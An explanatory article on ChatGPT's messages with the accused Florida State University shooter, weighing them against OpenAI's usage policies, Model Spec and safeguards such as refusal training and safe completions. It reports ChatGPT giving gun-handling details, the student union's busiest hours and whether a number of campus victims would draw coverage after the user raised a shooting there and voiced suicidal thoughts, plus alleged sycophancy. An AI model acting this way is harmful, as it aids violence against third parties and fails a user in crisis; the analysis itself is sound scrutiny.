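# ChatGPT's safeguards against violence planning and the Florida State University shooting

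## The attack, the chat messages and the Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there, who has pleaded not guilty. Ikner had been using ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, for more than a year, and he sent it his last question three minutes before the first shot. ChatGPT answered his questions about guns, news coverage of school shootings and the hours when the student union was busiest. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which denies responsibility. Most of the questions, taken one at a time, could have come from someone harmless, which makes it hard for a chatbot to identify a dangerous user.

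A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation. The user types a message, called a prompt, and a language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text) writes a reply. Users can also upload pictures. A series of prompts and replies makes up a chat, and the user can start a new one at any time. The model draws on earlier messages in the same chat when it replies, but from other chats it has only what a separate memory feature carries over. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI that this feature dates from 2024 and is on by default. It therefore matters a good deal which of Ikner's questions were in the same chat, but the public evidence on that is limited.

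### The attack and the murder case

According to the police timeline, the suspect, Ikner, reached a campus parking garage at about 11:00, left it at 11:51 and parked beside the student union at 11:57. He aimed a shotgun at a student, but it did not fire. He went back to the car for a handgun and began shooting at 11:57:24. Three minutes later, a campus police officer shot him in the jaw. The dead were Robert Morales, 57, who ran the university's dining services, and Tiru Chabba, 45, a regional vice-president of the catering company Aramark. Five other people survived gunshot wounds, and a sixth was hurt while running away, which is probably why some reports count five injured and others six. Both guns came from Ikner's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy.

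A grand jury indicted Ikner in May 2025 on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In August 2026 the court moved the trial from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, though many reports still give the earlier date. Defence lawyers had pointed to the volume of evidence and to concerns about Ikner's mental health. No jury will have weighed the messages before the trial, and claims about what he meant by them remain allegations.

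### The message record

The messages are public because the State Attorney's Office for Leon County, which is prosecuting Ikner, gave them to journalists who asked. WLRN (2026), a Florida public radio station, credits the Tallahassee television station WCTV with reporting them first. WBBJ published WCTV's account as *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. The Florida Phoenix, a non-profit news site, obtained more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024 and described them in an article that Orlando Weekly republished. WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) draws on the same files.

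Two lawsuits quote the messages at greater length. Chabba's widow filed *Complaint* (Joshi, 2026), and a woman wounded in the attack filed *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Askins, 2026). Both plaintiffs selected quotations to help win their cases. But where the lawsuits and news reports quote the same answer from ChatGPT, the wording matches, so the quotations seem accurate even where the commentary around them is partisan.

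Sources give three different figures for the size of this record. The total is 13,000 messages, which News4JAX (2026) also reports, citing the State Attorney's records. That is roughly thirty messages a day. The smaller figures describe what prosecutors may use at trial. WCTV found more than 270 "OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations" listed as exhibits in a filing of 31 July 2025, while *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, has more than 200 AI messages in evidence. These two figures may not conflict, since the first counts photographs and whole conversations and the second counts messages. The Washington Times (2026) wrongly presents "more than 200" as the number of messages Ikner exchanged with ChatGPT, which is too low by a factor of about sixty. The State Attorney, Jack Campbell, told WPTV that he would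 not discuss the ChatGPT evidence outside the courtroom.

Another error is one website's report that OpenAI had banned Ikner and that he came back under a new account. None of the newsrooms that read the logs mentions a ban, and OpenAI says that after the shooting it identified an account believed to be his and passed the information to the police. The website's story closely resembles what OpenAI told Canadian authorities about the person accused of the February 2026 attack in British Columbia, so somebody has probably confused the two cases.

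### Before April 2025

Most of the chat messages are about everyday matters. Ikner asked almost daily about homework, relationships, clothes, haircuts and losing weight, according to Orlando Weekly. The alarming messages are scattered among these over many months.

Suicide came up first in the chats. Orlando Weekly describes a string of suicidal admissions from late March 2024 onwards. Ikner also asked how police investigate suicides, how FSU handles them and whether a suicide in Tallahassee would make the news. WKMG ClickOrlando found that the replies moved between concern for him and clinical information like that from a web search. At times ChatGPT said it could not diagnose him, listed the symptoms of depression and suggested a counsellor. It also suggested a crisis line, in that instance without giving a number. WCTV found at least one mention of 988, the American suicide hotline, and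 Joshi counts two hotline messages in reply to numerous questions. On all these counts, ChatGPT rarely mentioned a crisis line.

In 2024 Ikner also asked ChatGPT about political violence. Nearly a year before the shooting, he asked, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people. A couple of months later Ikner asked how the American Revolution differed from modern terrorism, and he brought up McVeigh again in August and October. According to the two lawsuits, he also discussed Hitler, fascism and the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. In March 2025 he asked whether the attackers at Virginia Tech in 2007 and at Columbine High School in 1999 counted as terrorists, and ChatGPT replied that the Columbine pair were not terrorists as such. The lawsuits also list conversations that month about a shooting at FSU in 2014 and another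 at a Christian school in Nashville.

The conversation turned to violence months before the attack. Police1, a news site for police officers, relied on WCTV's account and wrongly reported that this happened only days before. It is fair to say that the practical questions with a reported date came at the very end, and that what came earlier was mostly historical or political.

According to both lawsuits, Ikner uploaded pictures of his stepmother's guns and ammunition "at different times", and ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use the guns. Neither complaint gives dates for the uploads, or for several other exchanges the plaintiffs describe about suppressors, the effects of ammunition and the lethality of certain wounds. Readers of the complaints therefore cannot tell whether these exchanges took place weeks before the attack, as part of a long interest in firearms, or on the morning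 of the attack, as part of the preparations.

### The last morning

On the evening of 16 April, Ikner told ChatGPT he believed God had given up on him. The next morning, WCTV reports, he again expressed suicidal thoughts. WKMG ClickOrlando quotes him asking what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and describes ChatGPT trying to console him. He then asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" Within two seconds, ChatGPT forecast the lockdown, live coverage, politicians' statements and vigils. Askins quotes its closing offer to break down how events would unfold in Florida or how students and staff might feel.

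Ikner then asked when the last school shooting had been and why it had not been on television. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. ChatGPT gave a rule of thumb and listed circumstances that tend to increase coverage. About a minute later he asked whether a particular number of victims at FSU would be enough. ChatGPT said it would, pointed to the coverage of the 2014 shooting on the campus and offered to say more about how coverage varies between institutions.

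The Post Millennial's *ChatGPT told FSU shooter to target children* presents the answer about coverage as an instruction. In the text that Joshi quotes, ChatGPT mentioned children among several factors that affect how much attention a shooting receives. The quoted text does not suggest that he shoot children or anyone else, though it was a disturbing answer to give someone who had just asked about a shooting at his own university.

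Over the next two hours, Ikner's questions became practical. He asked how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun, how their safety mechanisms worked, whether most school shooters are convicted, whether Florida has maximum-security prisons and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT gave detailed, technical answers about the guns. It said the union was busiest during a weekday lunchtime window, and the shooting took place within that window.

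ChatGPT did ask Ikner about his purpose at one point, according to Orlando Weekly's account of that morning. In an exchange about whether one gun's ammunition would work in another, it warned that the combination was dangerous and then asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" In the next sentence it offered to recommend the right firearm or ammunition, so the question reads as part of a product recommendation rather than a check on intent. No published excerpt includes a reply from Ikner. WCTV found no sign in the logs that ChatGPT had challenged him about his suicidal thoughts, the campus or the guns.

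His final message, at 11:54, asked about the safety on the shotgun. ChatGPT explained it in detail and offered to tailor the answer if he had a different model. According to the police timeline, he had left the garage three minutes before this message and parked by the union three minutes after it. Joshi describes him as already parked when he asked, which is hard to reconcile with those times. The shotgun then failed to fire, and he did all his shooting with the handgun.

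The order of events is different in the state's lawsuit. According to the attorney general's complaint, ChatGPT explained the Glock to Ikner minutes before the attack, and he asked about a shooting at FSU after asking about the student union and ammunition. According to the reported logs, ChatGPT explained the Glock earlier, the question at 11:54 was about the shotgun, and he asked about a shooting at FSU early in the sequence, before 9:27. The state's version is milder in one respect, because if the FSU question came first, ChatGPT gave every practical answer that morning after he had raised the idea of a shooting on his own campus.

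### Which messages shared a chat

No published account shows where one chat ended and the next began. Joshi refers to "hundreds of chats" over the whole period and "final conversations" on the last day.

The question about a number of victims at FSU makes sense only as a follow-up to the one before it, so the two almost certainly shared a chat. WKMG ClickOrlando describes the consoling exchange and the question about the country's reaction as parts of one conversation. The position of the student-union question is less certain. WTXL, a Tallahassee station, lists it after the questions about media attention and just before "the chat went silent", and WKMG ClickOrlando also puts it last. But Orlando Weekly and WCTV both put the shotgun question last. One simple explanation is that the questions about FSU, the media and the union were in one chat and the shotgun question was in another. That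 is a guess based on the order in which reporters tell the story, and the full transcripts could prove it wrong.

If the guess is right, the question about a shooting at FSU was already in the model's context when it gave the union's busy hours, so it needed no memory feature to connect them. ChatGPT did not reliably connect information across separate chats. Days before the attack, it recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian, according to Joshi. In March 2025, however, it helped him write to a girlfriend he had met online and showed no sign of linking this to an earlier exchange, in which it had told him that a relationship with a 15-year-old he had met online was illegal.

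### The attorney general's account of the "advice"

Uthmeier announced a first, civil inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, days after the logs became news. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) quotes his demand for answers on activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". On 21 April he announced that the Office of Statewide Prosecution had also opened a criminal investigation after an initial review of the logs. He told reporters that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice to the shooter", according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Florida's probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting* (2026). He added that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder".

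The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026) quotes five specific claims by the attorney general about the chatbot's advice. Each can be compared with the published parts of the chat logs.

| What Uthmeier said ChatGPT advised on | What the published accounts contain |
|---|---|
| What type of gun to use | ChatGPT identified guns in Ikner's photographs and explained how they work. It offered to recommend a firearm. No published excerpt has it choosing one. |
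| Which ammunition went with which gun | A close match. Ikner asked about one combination; ChatGPT warned against it and, according to Joshi, also mentioned a specialist product. |
| Whether a gun would be useful at short range | Joshi and Askins both describe an answer about a shotgun's lethality at close range. Neither quotes it. |
| What time of day he would meet more people | Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT named a lunchtime window. The question did not mention a shooting. |
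| Where on campus he would find more people | Ikner named the student union himself. No published excerpt has ChatGPT suggesting a place. |

The claims about ammunition and timing therefore rest on real exchanges, and the one about short range probably does. The claim about place seems to attribute to ChatGPT a choice that Ikner had already made, and the claim about the type of gun goes further than anything published so far. The public has seen only a small part of the logs, but Uthmeier's prosecutors have had access to them and may have passages that would fill these gaps. On present evidence, "advised" is a strong word for what ChatGPT did. It answered factual questions, some of them just after Ikner had asked about a shooting at his own university, and it kept offering further help.

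### The subpoenas and the state of the investigation

Prosecutors are exploring a theory based on Florida law, under which a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. Uthmeier conceded at the announcement that this was uncharted territory and that he was not certain OpenAI was criminally liable. He said the investigation would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

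The Florida Attorney General's Office's press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists what the subpoenas request. For the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, prosecutors want all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police, including how the company reports possible crimes. Where a policy changed, they want each version and the date of the change. They also want charts of OpenAI's senior managers and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last of which is the day of the shooting, as well as the company's public statements about the attack.

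The start date coincides with the first month of Ikner's messages, so the state should be able to learn which rules were in force at each stage of the conversation. Surprisingly, the published list does not include records of how OpenAI's systems handled Ikner's account, such as whether any message set off an alert or whether an employee ever looked at one. The prosecutors may be seeking those records by other means. Without them, they could establish what OpenAI's policies required but not whether anyone at the company had noticed him.

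On 1 June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case that extends well beyond the shooting to issues such as the safety of children who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, described the criminal investigation as ongoing. *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that a state investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would push for new laws to penalise chatbot companies that abet crimes. His push for new laws suggests some doubt about how far the existing ones reach, though a prosecutor can seek new laws and still believe that the existing ones apply.

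*Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports the most recent step. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until it had further safety measures in place. *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (WFSU, 2026) shows that the request is part of the civil lawsuit of 1 June. By then the separate criminal investigation was five months old, and the state had announced no charge against OpenAI or anyone who works there. It does not appear to have brought one since.

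## What OpenAI's rules say about violence and weapons

Two sets of OpenAI's rules are relevant to Ikner's questions. The usage policies set out what users may do with ChatGPT, and a user who breaks them can lose access to it. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, including which requests they should decline. A user can break the usage policies by asking a question that the model was right to answer under the Model Spec. The claims that Ikner broke the usage policies and that ChatGPT violated the Model Spec therefore need separate evidence.

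OpenAI has rewritten both documents since the attack on 17 April 2025, and parts of the newer texts are stricter about weapons and violence. Whether anyone broke a rule that day depends on the versions then in force.

### The usage policies

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists a revision on 29 January 2025 and the next one on 29 October 2025, so the January 2025 revision applied on the day of the attack. The previous version, from January 2024, covered roughly the first eleven months of Ikner's messages.

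OpenAI described the January 2025 revision in one line as an update to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws". That seems to refer to the clause on obeying the law, so the clause on harm and weapons probably carried over from 2024. WiredWhite, a third-party website, reproduces the 2024 clause, which begins "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others". The examples that follow include promoting suicide, injuring others, destroying property and using the service to "develop or use weapons". A separate clause banned promoting or engaging in illegal activity.

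In this wording, weapons are one example of harm and have no separate entry. OpenAI had deliberately chosen broad principles. In January 2024 it dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, and its spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", according to *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording*. Because the clause is about harming people, the more natural reading is that a question about a gun breaks the rule if the user means to hurt someone with it. Read literally, "use weapons" could also cover a hunter who asks how to clean a rifle, but that reading is strained.

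The 29 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) instead lists prohibited uses. These include "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The use of weapons, including conventional ones such as guns, now has its own entry. The current version, in effect since 20 November 2026, contains both entries unchanged.

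OpenAI published the newer wording six months after the attack, so it doesn't show what Ikner was allowed to ask in April 2025. A critic could argue that this wording prohibits asking how to fire a handgun, whatever the reason. That is debatable, because both entries come under the heading "Protect people", which suggests that purpose still matters.

### The Model Spec in April 2025

OpenAI first released the Model Spec in May 2024, two months after Ikner's earliest message, and updated it in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published specifications. The version in force at the time of the shooting was OpenAI (2025), dated 11 April, six days earlier. It assigns each rule a level of authority. The main clauses on violence, dual-use information and intent have the highest level, "platform", so users cannot switch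 them off.

A clause of the Model Spec headed "Assume best intentions" says the model should never refuse a request unless another rule requires it to. If a request is ambiguous and the rules allow some reasonable reading of it, the model should assume that reading and not judge the user. OpenAI had stressed this approach two months before the attack in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which embraced "intellectual freedom" and said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model was not causing significant harm. OpenAI also intended the Spec to cover every reason for refusing all or part of a request, so a refusal for any other reason would violate it.

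The main limit concerns dual-use information, which has both harmless and harmful uses. The model should not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people. Where the information also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". In OpenAI's example, the model may describe methamphetamine in general terms but may not give a recipe, whatever the user's reason. The clause's other examples are about bombs and pathogens, and none covers firearms, so it is hard to say how much detail about an ordinary, legal gun is too much.

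OpenAI conceded that this approach can still give useful information to people who intend harm. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer too. OpenAI called such use "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and left it to be handled under its usage policies.

Under OpenAI's clause on illicit behaviour, the model should refuse to help users who indicate illicit intent, even with information it would give in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the behaviour. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse a user who asks for help building a bomb and wants its volume calculated, but answer a user who only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The second user mentions a bomb "without suggesting intent" and doesn't ask how to build one,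 so the model has no reason to refuse.

The same clause also says that when intent is unclear, the model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" as a way of deciding whether to refuse. Under this rule, ChatGPT could not have asked Ikner why he wanted to know about the student union and made its answer depend on his reply. It did ask once what he planned to do with some ammunition, but the question was part of a product recommendation, so it probably did not break the rule. A likely reason for the rule is that such questions offend honest users and don't stop dishonest ones from lying.

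OpenAI also gave an example in which a user writes "I want to shoot someone". The preferred reply suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a minor fault and offering advice on getting a gun as a violation. None of Ikner's published messages is as explicit as the one in this example.

Another clause requires the model to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when it identifies a dangerous situation. The examples involve accidents and threats to the user, such as a gas leak, a stranger loitering outside the house or unstable scaffolding, and none involves a user who may endanger others. In unclear cases, which OpenAI illustrates with live video, the model should wait for a sufficient signal before speaking up. The clause is broad enough to apply to a planned shooting, but training a model on these examples would do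 little to help it recognise one.

The Spec does not directly specify how much of a conversation should count as evidence of intent. However, a platform-level rule requires the model to consider context beyond the literal wording of instructions, including "user history if available". The rule is mostly about working out what users want, but it is hard to reconcile with treating each message in isolation.

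These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI wrote in the April text that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. The April text was six days old when the model answered Ikner, so it had probably not shaped that model. But OpenAI (2025) had already warned in the version of 12 February, in the same words as in April, that a model might cause harm by "giving advice that helps the user carry out a violent act".

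### Red lines and other later additions

The Spec's "red-line principles" also came too late to apply to this case, since the April 2025 text does not contain them. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) committed to the principle that its models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", and listed acts of violence first among the examples. The acts it names are atrocities such as genocide, war crimes and torture, but a mass shooting would surely count as a severe harm too. The red lines guide OpenAI's policies as a whole, while more specific instructions govern individual replies. The instructions on good intentions and dual-use information are the same in both versions, so the red lines may have changed less in practice than their tone suggests.

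In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. These principles would not have covered Ikner, who was 20.

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation. Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the document similar overall in philosophy and practice.

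The addition most relevant to a case like Ikner's is a subsection headed "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the guidance extends to earlier conversations. Judging by Mowshowitz's account, the subsection is mostly about tailoring answers to the user without over-generalising, and spotting danger is at most a side benefit. OpenAI admits that its models do not fully reflect the Spec.

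A day after publishing it, OpenAI announced product changes that cover several of Ikner's subjects. ChatGPT would give teenagers less information about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless, and would limit its reconstructions of past mass attacks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). The company expected to start within weeks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the limits apply "regardless of a user's age". ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

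Ending chats departs from OpenAI's April 2025 instruction that the model never quit a conversation about mental health. On the morning of the attack, Ikner wrote about both suicide and shootings. The new measures suggest that OpenAI saw room for improvement, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's earlier answers broke the rules of the time.

### The rules applied to Ikner's questions

Whether Ikner broke the usage policies depends almost entirely on why he asked his questions, which is disputed. If he asked them in order to carry out an attack, as the plaintiffs allege, he was using the service to harm others. If he asked out of curiosity or fear, he probably broke no rule. Whether the model broke a rule depends much more on the particular question than on his motive.

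| Kind of question | Did the user break a rule? | Did the model break a rule? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a gun works | Yes, if he meant to shoot people | Possibly | The full answers, and the earlier messages in the same chat |
| When a building is busy | Yes, if he was choosing a time for an attack | Not on this question alone | Whether the question about a shooting at FSU was in the same chat |
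| How the media cover shootings | Yes, if he was deciding how many people to shoot | Not on the general question; arguably on the one about victims at FSU | What OpenAI counts as a "strategic insight" |
| How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | Yes, if the answer was part of his planning | Probably not a rule on violence | His purpose, and what he had just written about suicide |
| What happens to school shooters | Doubtful, even if he was planning an attack | No | His purpose, for the user's rule only |

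The gun questions are the hardest to judge. Reporters describe ChatGPT's answers as detailed and technical, and the Spec required the model to leave out step-by-step instructions that could amplify the risk of harm. But millions of Americans own guns legally, and a careful owner needs to know how a safety mechanism works. In OpenAI's closest example, which involves a beginner with a chainsaw, the preferred reply recommends professional guidance on safe handling. By that standard, explaining a safety mechanism seems permissible, ideally with similar advice. The alleged answers about lethality at close range are more doubtful because they have less to do with safe handling. The lawsuits describe those answers without quoting them, so their level of detail is unknown.

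The order of the messages makes the gun answers look worse. Before asking how to fire two guns, Ikner had asked about a shooting at his own university and about how many victims would bring media coverage. He had not stated a plan, but under the Spec a user only has to *indicate* illicit intent. In OpenAI's example of a harmless mention of a bomb, nothing suggests intent. There is a reasonable argument that ChatGPT should have stopped helping with the guns if all these messages were in one chat. But if the shotgun question at 11:54 began a new chat, it looked like something any new owner might ask.

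The student-union question depends even more on context. Students ask when places are busy to avoid the queue, and no clause in the Spec covers such a question. Refusing to answer it in an ordinary chat would have been a mistake under OpenAI's rules. Only the earlier mention of a shooting at FSU could make a refusal correct.

Journalists, researchers and worried parents all have reasons to ask how the press covers shootings, and a factual answer fits OpenAI's commitment to open discussion. But Ikner followed up by asking whether a particular number of victims at a named university would be enough for media coverage, and ChatGPT said it would. For someone who wants attention, this comes close to a strategic insight, since it links the scale of an attack to its result. It may be the hardest of the published answers to defend under the Spec. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT made a factual observation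 about the news, gave no steps and was right to assume the best about a morbid question. The Spec's wording is loose enough to support either view.

The question about the country's reaction has obvious innocent explanations. For example, a student at FSU might well worry about another shooting after the one there in 2014. Nothing in the Spec prohibits predicting vigils and news coverage. But Ikner had expressed suicidal thoughts that morning, and OpenAI had separate guidance on suicide. Its example of a good reply to a suicidal user in the United States includes the 988 crisis line. If ChatGPT consoled him that morning without directing him to any help, it fell short of this guidance more clearly than of any rule about violence.

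Questions about convictions and prisons are the easiest to justify answering. The Spec allows the model to give neutral, factual information about possible consequences even when a user has revealed an illicit purpose. An honest answer about punishment might also deter someone from violence.

### Purpose and what the model can know

The rule for users depends on their purpose, which the model cannot observe directly. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that a model has only the current exchange to go on and can rarely determine what a user intends or will do with the answer. In April 2025, the Spec addressed this by requiring the model to assume good intentions and barring it from asking questions to test them. A user who hides a violent purpose will therefore often get the same answer as a harmless user, and giving that answer complies with the model's rules.

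In the April 2025 Spec, OpenAI wrote that many violations of its usage policies are "difficult to address at the level of model behavior" because they concern what people do with the text afterwards. It left these mainly to the wider system around the model, which includes monitoring and action against accounts. Whether anything could stop ChatGPT from helping a user who concealed a violent plan on 17 April therefore depended on how those systems worked.

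This limits what either side can prove from the rules alone. Even if ChatGPT followed the Spec, OpenAI could still be at fault, because it wrote the Spec and chose how much trust to build into it. Florida also can't establish that ChatGPT malfunctioned by showing that Ikner broke the usage policies.

The problem is smaller when users reveal their purpose. Asking how many victims at one's own university would make the news reveals much more than asking about a shotgun's safety, which reveals almost nothing. The April 2025 Spec required the model to act on indicated intent, but OpenAI did not specify how much indirect evidence was enough.

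## How ChatGPT's safeguards work and why it answered

OpenAI has four main safeguards against people using ChatGPT for violence. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them only in part. It also scans conversations automatically, has trained staff read some of the flagged ones, and bans users who break its rules. Training affects each reply as the model writes it. The other safeguards deal mostly with the user and often apply after the model has replied, so they could have flagged Ikner's account without preventing any particular answer.

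OpenAI's fullest public descriptions of this system date from August 2025 and April 2026, so parts of it may have worked differently on 17 April 2025.

### Training the model to refuse

A model learns from examples and rewards when to refuse a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the company's approach until then. Trainers treated each request as safe or unsafe, and taught the model to answer safe requests fully and refuse unsafe ones outright. OpenAI also taught its reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to check requests against its content policy.

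The weakness of refusal training is that it relies on the intent suggested by the user's wording. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two requests to o3, a reasoning model, for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the request that read like a physics exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material from a distance. This is a single example, chosen by researchers arguing for a replacement for refusal training, but it shows how much the response can depend on phrasing.

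Most of Ikner's practical questions resembled the request that o3 answered, in that he asked for facts in neutral language without saying why he wanted them.

Orlando Weekly reports that four days before the attack, ChatGPT did stop his sexual role play about a fellow student when his requests became more extreme. So either the model's training or a filter on its replies was working on his account, at least for explicit requests.

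Askins argues that OpenAI had weakened this safeguard. She says ChatGPT refused to discuss certain dangerous subjects until early 2024, and that OpenAI softened those refusals with the first Model Spec in May 2024 and later revisions. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions, which fits her argument. But it is much less clear that an older model would have refused a plain question about a gun's safety catch.

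### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, trained with a new method called safe completions. Trainers now score the safety of the model's reply rather than the request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess which. A model trained with safe completions can explain the subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail.

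The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail to a riskier one, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. In the second, the model writes its own replies and two other models score each of them from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 if the reply fully complies with OpenAI's policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation. The helpfulness score is high if the reply does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. The reward is one score multiplied by the other:

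reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed, dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe partial answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. With these invented scores, training would push the model towards the partial answer.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Under the old policy, the model refused if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. Graders look for step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for carrying out the act. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example. If a user clearly states an intent to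 cause harm, it should refuse even information the policy would otherwise allow.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model marked each reply safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe replies for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a controlled experiment, the researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe as the other on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher for helpfulness, largely because it offered explanations and alternatives instead of just refusing. The researchers saw a similar pattern when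 they compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways.

Tests like this measure how often a model's replies break the company's policy, as judged by the company's own graders. They are useful for comparing two training methods but much less informative about a case like Ikner's, because the researchers classified each user's intent from the prompt alone. A model could do very well on such a test and still miss a plan that emerges over several harmless-looking questions.

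Safe completions might have changed some of the answers Ikner received. Explaining how to operate a gun is procedural guidance, so a newer model might have given only general safety advice and suggested an instructor. It might also have answered in full, since the same facts are in the owner's manual. But the answer about the student union's busiest hours has no safer version. Whether it is dangerous depends on who is asking, so the model would still have needed some sign of harmful intent before withholding it, and none of Ikner's published messages clearly states such an intent.

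*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model's refusals more constructive without changing which requests it refuses. The method would not have helped here, because ChatGPT did not refuse the questions about guns, the media or the student union.

### The model and its memory in April 2025

No published account names the model that answered Ikner, but it was probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the launch of GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and compares it with GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o had been the default until then. Ikner could instead have been using another model available in April 2025, such as the preview of GPT-4.5. His earliest messages, from March 2024, must have gone to an older model.

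ChatGPT was probably also searching the web that morning. According to Orlando Weekly, it told Ikner that the last school shooting had taken place two days earlier. A model could not have learned that in training, because training ends well before the model is released.

Both lawsuits emphasise sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Their best evidence is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew at the end of April 2025 because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". But in the statement that Askins quotes, OpenAI said it had released the update the previous week, which was after the shooting, so Ikner had been using an earlier version. That version may have had the same fault to a lesser degree, since Joshi alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 about how GPT-4o interacted with users. Joshi also criticises OpenAI for cutting safety testing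 and for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, but most of those complaints concern models that Ikner was probably not using.

ChatGPT's memory feature determined what information the model could use from other chats. The Florida Attorney General's Office says OpenAI marketed the feature as making the chatbot more helpful. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports a claim in another lawsuit that OpenAI introduced a new memory feature in April 2025 that was on by default. It is not known whether Ikner's account had that feature by April 17, or whether he had left memory on.

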